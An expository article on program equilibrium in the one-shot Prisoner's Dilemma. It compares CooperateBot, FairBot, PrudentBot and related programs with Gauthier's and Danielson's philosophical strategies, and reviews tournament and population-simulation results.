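Philosophers had already argued about unconditional cooperators in the 1980s. Gauthier proposed that a rational person should become a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with people they expect to cooperate and defects against the rest. In Mintoff's account, a constrained maximizer cooperates if they expect to do better than under universal defection. Cooperating with CooperateBot gives 2 and universal defection would give 1, so a constrained maximizer cooperates.

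Peter Danielson thought this was too generous. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only if the other player would both cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. Unconditional cooperators fail the second condition, so it exploits them. *The Visible Hand of Morality* (Danielson 1988), a review of Gauthier's book, credits the strategy to the game theorist Nigel Howard. Danielson claimed that the strategy solved the Prisoner's Dilemma, although he acknowledged that nobody had yet tested it in a tournament. He also wrote versions of the strategies as programs that could examine each other.

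Barasz and colleagues cite neither philosopher, but Gauthier's and Danielson's players get the same results as FairBot and PrudentBot:

| Player | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Despite the resemblance, Danielson's rule depends on what the opponent *would* do if the player defected, whereas PrudentBot checks the opponent's move against DefectBot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the philosophers' definitions don't settle how either player would treat a copy of itself. Danielson had to build approximations that cooperated with their copies, whereas Löb's theorem guarantees this result for FairBot and PrudentBot.

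The moral disagreement is much the same in both cases. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) illustrates it with two merchants. Gauthier's merchant always sells at a fair price, while Danielson's does so only if the buyer bargains. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster", and Danielson addressed the charge in "A Moral Monster?", a chapter of *Artificial Morality* (1992).

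According to Philipps, Danielson argued that tolerating unconditional cooperators also supports those who prey on them. Reciprocal cooperators would drive out both groups, much as a farmer might kill the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Philipps found this reasoning unacceptable when applied to real people. He wrote that the same logic would allow a country to expel asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of a target. Danielson's defence appeals to the benefits for everyone else, so it gives the exploited cooperators no reason to accept their treatment.

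## When defecting against CooperateBot costs more than it gains

Defecting against CooperateBot earns a higher payoff in that match, but it may lower your payoff in others. Every opponent can read your program, so some may check how it treats CooperateBot or DefectBot and choose their move accordingly.

### Opponents that check how you treat the two bots

Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore cooperates only with programs that fail the most basic test, which is to defect against DefectBot.

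Another program could instead check whether its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. In 2013 a LessWrong user ran a tournament for programs that read each other's code, and the sample entry in the rules made this check. One entrant then announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot. According to another user, the program submitted did the reverse. Participants called this rule "JusticeBot", but they also used that name for a check on how opponents treat FairBot, so "CooperateBot judge" is a clearer name for the first.

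| Program | Payoff against TrollBot | Payoff against a CooperateBot judge |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot gains a point on FairBot for every CooperateBot it meets and loses one for every judge. The judge can also be a target. It checks only what you do to CooperateBot, so you can cooperate with CooperateBot, defect against the judge and get 3. Against *m* CooperateBots and *n* judges, the totals are:

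| Your policy | Total | With 3 CooperateBots and 2 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Defect against both | 3m + n | 11 |
| Cooperate with both | 2m + 2n | 10 |
| Cooperate with CooperateBot, defect against the judge | 2m + 3n | 12 |

Defecting against CooperateBot beats the second policy if there are more CooperateBots than judges, but it beats the third only if there are more than twice as many.

One participant in the 2013 discussion gave a modal agent that follows the third policy. It cooperates with any program that PA proves will cooperate with PrudentBot. CooperateBot passes this test, so the agent cooperates with it, and the judge then cooperates with the agent. The judge defects against PrudentBot and so fails the test, which means the agent defects against the judge and gets 3. The agent also defects against DefectBot and reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot, PrudentBot and a copy of itself.

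### Why no program is best against every opponent

For any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. X then gets at most 1, while other programs can get 3. So no program is the best choice against every opponent.

An opponent that picks out one exact program text is contrived, but restricting the game to modal agents doesn't remove the problem. If two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot.

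Barasz and colleagues also describe JustBot, which cooperates with any program that PA proves will cooperate with FairBot. It makes the same moves as FairBot but doesn't check how you treat JustBot itself. You could get 3 by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against JustBot, as a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code does. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents respond to behaviour, and FairBot and JustBot always behave alike.

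Slow cooperators pose a further difficulty. For each number K, WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues omit the proof because it is long, but suggest a method that gives a short argument.

The method works out a match in layers, numbered from 0. At each layer, "PA proves p" counts as true if p was true at every earlier layer. Layer 0 has no earlier layers, so everything counts as provable there. The moves of modal agents eventually stop changing, and those final moves are the actual result of the match.

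1. At layers 0 to K, WaitFairBot's consistency condition is false, so it defects against every program, just as DefectBot does.
2. At any later layer, it cooperates only if its opponent cooperated at layer K and at every layer since.
3. Take a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. From some layer *n* onwards, its move against DefectBot is always to defect.
4. If K is at least *n*, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot at layer K, because nothing has yet distinguished WaitFairBot from DefectBot.
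5. WaitFairBot therefore never cooperates with the agent.

A program that refuses to cooperate with DefectBot must therefore give up some willing partners, and it gets at most 1 from each of them instead of 2.

In the forum discussion of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues, one person objected that refusing to cooperate without a proof means, in practice, defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than you. Another replied that a sophisticated program can still make itself easy to predict by acting at once on any simple proof it finds and using its more powerful methods only when it finds none. PrudentBot can cooperate with such a program, however powerful those methods are.

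Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents it is likely to meet. They expect some opponents to ignore predictions, like CooperateBot, and others to use them in a meaningful way, like FairBot. They don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, though they haven't formalised this argument. The 2013 tournament is a partial counterexample, since its organiser wrote a CooperateBot judge just to illustrate the rules. But the organiser and many entrants already knew CooperateBot as a standard test, so it is weak evidence about opponents that nobody designed with the two bots in mind.

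### Opponents that copy your move against a simpler program

Another participant in the 2013 discussion proposed a series of opponents. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level runs your program against the level below it and copies your move. Level 1 is thus a CooperateBot judge that runs your code instead of searching for a proof.

PrudentBot defects against level 0 and gets 3. Level 1 copies that defection, so PrudentBot defects in return, and the same happens at every higher level. Against one opponent from each level from 0 to N, PrudentBot gets 3 + N. FairBot cooperates throughout and gets 2(N + 1).

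| Highest level, N | PrudentBot (N + 3) | FairBot (2N + 2) | Best possible (2N + 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| 10 | 13 | 22 | 23 |

The best possible program cooperates at every level except the highest, where no further opponent will copy its defection, so it has to know which level is the highest.

One participant suggested defecting only against level 0, which is CooperateBot. The program gets 3 points from CooperateBot but 0 from level 1, which copies the defection. When N is at least 1, its total is 2N + 1, one point less than FairBot's.

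Someone else was willing to defect at every level unless the higher levels were more common than CooperateBots. This is the right threshold for choosing between PrudentBot and FairBot, because PrudentBot gains one point at level 0 and loses one at each higher level.

In 2019 Oesterheld published ε-grounded FairBot, a randomised program that works in a similar way. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one simulated copy cooperates immediately. The others copy that move in turn, so both players cooperate.

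ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, either immediately or by copying it, so it gets 2. Against DefectBot it cooperates with probability ε, so its average payoff is 1 − ε and it is slightly exploitable.

On the ladder, a program can recognise the highest level by its code and defect only there. It can't do this against ε-grounded FairBot, whose code is the same in every simulation. A program that always defects against ε-grounded FairBot gets 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average, while one that always cooperates gets 2, so cooperating is better whenever ε is less than ½.

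In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider simulation more practical than searching for proofs. Another program can run a large neural network even if it is impossible to prove anything about the network's output.

### When you can't tell which opponent you face

Suppose your opponent is CooperateBot with probability p and otherwise PrudentBot. If PrudentBot can predict your move and match it, the calculation is the same as for an opponent that might be a copy of you, so defecting is better only if p is more than ½. The threshold depends on the payoffs. A forum post that makes the same calculation uses payoffs of 10 for exploiting a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, which makes defecting better if p is more than ⅜.

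The calculation assumes that your program can recognise DefectBot but can't tell CooperateBot from PrudentBot. A program that knew nothing about its opponent and cooperated anyway would be a CooperateBot, and PrudentBot would exploit it. The forum post also leaves open how to combine reasoning about probabilities with Löb's theorem.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a broader kind of uncertainty. Their eight programs include CooperateBot, DefectBot and a FairBot with a limit on proof length. Each program receives only a probability for each possible opponent. It cooperates if the opponents it would normally cooperate with have a high enough total probability.

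When the required probability was 0.5, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the programs' information removed 14% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was. At 0.8, the figure was 48%. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. (These figures are for information about how the opponent behaves. For information about its code, the figure at 0.5 was 7%.)

### CooperateBots in a population

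Treating CooperateBots well can also affect which opponents you meet later. Imagine a large population of programs that meet at random, in which those with higher payoffs become more common. Let *c*, *f* and *d* be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and DefectBots, adding up to 1. Their average payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 2c + 2f = 2 − 2d
- FairBot: 2c + 2f + d = 2 − d
- DefectBot: 3c + f + d = 1 + 2c

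Without DefectBots, CooperateBots and FairBots both get 2, so the share of CooperateBots can rise by chance, which biologists call drift. If a few DefectBots arrive, they do better than FairBots whenever CooperateBots outnumber FairBots (*c* > *f*). With 60% CooperateBots, 39% FairBots and 1% DefectBots, the payoffs are 1.98, 1.99 and 2.2.

The DefectBots' success is temporary as long as some FairBots survive. FairBots score higher than CooperateBots while any DefectBots are present, so FairBots eventually outnumber CooperateBots. DefectBots then score lower than FairBots and decline, after which drift can start again.

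A population of PrudentBots keeps CooperateBots out, because a CooperateBot gets 0 from nearly every match while the PrudentBots get 2 from each other. Danielson relied on this effect when he defended exploiting unconditional cooperators. But the protection isn't permanent. FairBots and PrudentBots get the same payoff when no CooperateBots or DefectBots are present, so FairBots can replace the PrudentBots by drift, and CooperateBots can then spread among the FairBots.

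Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of their eight programs from 1,000 random starting mixtures, with every program able to read its opponent's code. All 1,000 runs ended in full cooperation, with the following survivors:

| Surviving programs | Runs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, limited FairBot and CooperateBot judge | 955 |
| Limited FairBot and CooperateBot judge | 30 |
| Limited FairBot only | 8 |
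| CooperateBot and limited FairBot | 7 |

The judge is called TitForTatBot in the paper. The limited FairBot survived every time, and the three programs that exploit CooperateBot always died out. The simulation used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which made mutual defection less attractive than on the usual scale. With these payoffs, a DefectBot entering a mixture of CooperateBots and FairBots would outscore them only if more than two-thirds were CooperateBots, compared with more than half on the usual scale.

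These results are weak evidence against PrudentBot, which wasn't in the population. The three exploiters were DefectBot and two programs from the 2013 tournament. In the simulation, both tournament programs cooperated with the limited FairBot while it defected against them. PrudentBot would never cooperate with a program that defects against it.

Duclaux and colleagues also examined a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length. To cooperate with a copy of itself, it must prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, which means proving that a search for a proof fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the same limit as the search, so it is not known whether the two copies cooperate.

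If it can, this PrudentBot also cooperates with the limited FairBot. It would then do better than the surviving programs wherever CooperateBots outnumber judges by more than two to one. If it can't, it does no better than DefectBot against any of the survivors.

### Results from tournaments

LessWrong users have held at least three relevant tournaments. In the 2011 tournament, programs played 100-round matches and couldn't read each other's code. Four people submitted DefectBot, which the organiser entered only once. It drew one match and won the rest, but scored only 3,174 points in total. The variants of tit-for-tat, which mostly repeat the opponent's last move, averaged 7,197. In a second contest, where successful strategies multiplied, DefectBot was extinct by the sixth generation. Nobody submitted CooperateBot. Opponents could retaliate in later rounds, so the results don't carry over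 directly to a single round.

The 2013 tournament was much closer to the game considered here. Each of the 21 programs could read its opponent's code and played every other program once. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports that the top three scored 39, 38 and 36, and that all of them ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. The three CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. Nobody submitted a plain DefectBot, but a program by the user selbram defected in every match and scored 34.

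Because chance mattered so much, one reader ran the tournament another 100 times. Some of the average scores were:

| Program | Average score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn's program, which cooperated only with CooperateBots | 37.08 | 1 |
| selbram's program, which always defected | 36.15 | 2 |
| Margaret Sy's program, the original winner | 34.95 | 3 |
| The three CooperateBots | 26.06–26.12 | 16–18 |

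Quinn's program came first even though it cooperated with three CooperateBots it could have exploited. Quinn chose this, the third policy in the earlier calculation, in the hope of tricking programs that checked for such cooperation. That policy may explain the lead over selbram's program, though Mennen's page doesn't break down the difference. The high score for constant defection also reflects a weak field, since most of the programs that cooperated with selbram's would have cooperated with a plain DefectBot too.

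The possibility of judges influenced other entrants. One had planned a program that, like PrudentBot, would defect against programs that cooperate with DefectBot, but dropped this condition for fear of judges. The entrant regretted this after seeing three CooperateBots in the results. One person who submitted a CooperateBot had first simulated strategies from the forum discussion, many of which checked how opponents treated CooperateBot. CooperateBot did well in that simulation but poorly in the tournament, which had more random and defecting programs.

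Another tournament in 2014 again used 100-round matches, but let programs simulate each other. DefectBot never got past the first stage in 1,000 runs. One of the joint winners, CheeseBot, defected against any opponent that didn't defect against DefectBot. The other, DavidMonRoBot, looked for opponents that didn't simulate it and tried to exploit them. Its author found only three such opponents among the other entries and thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well.
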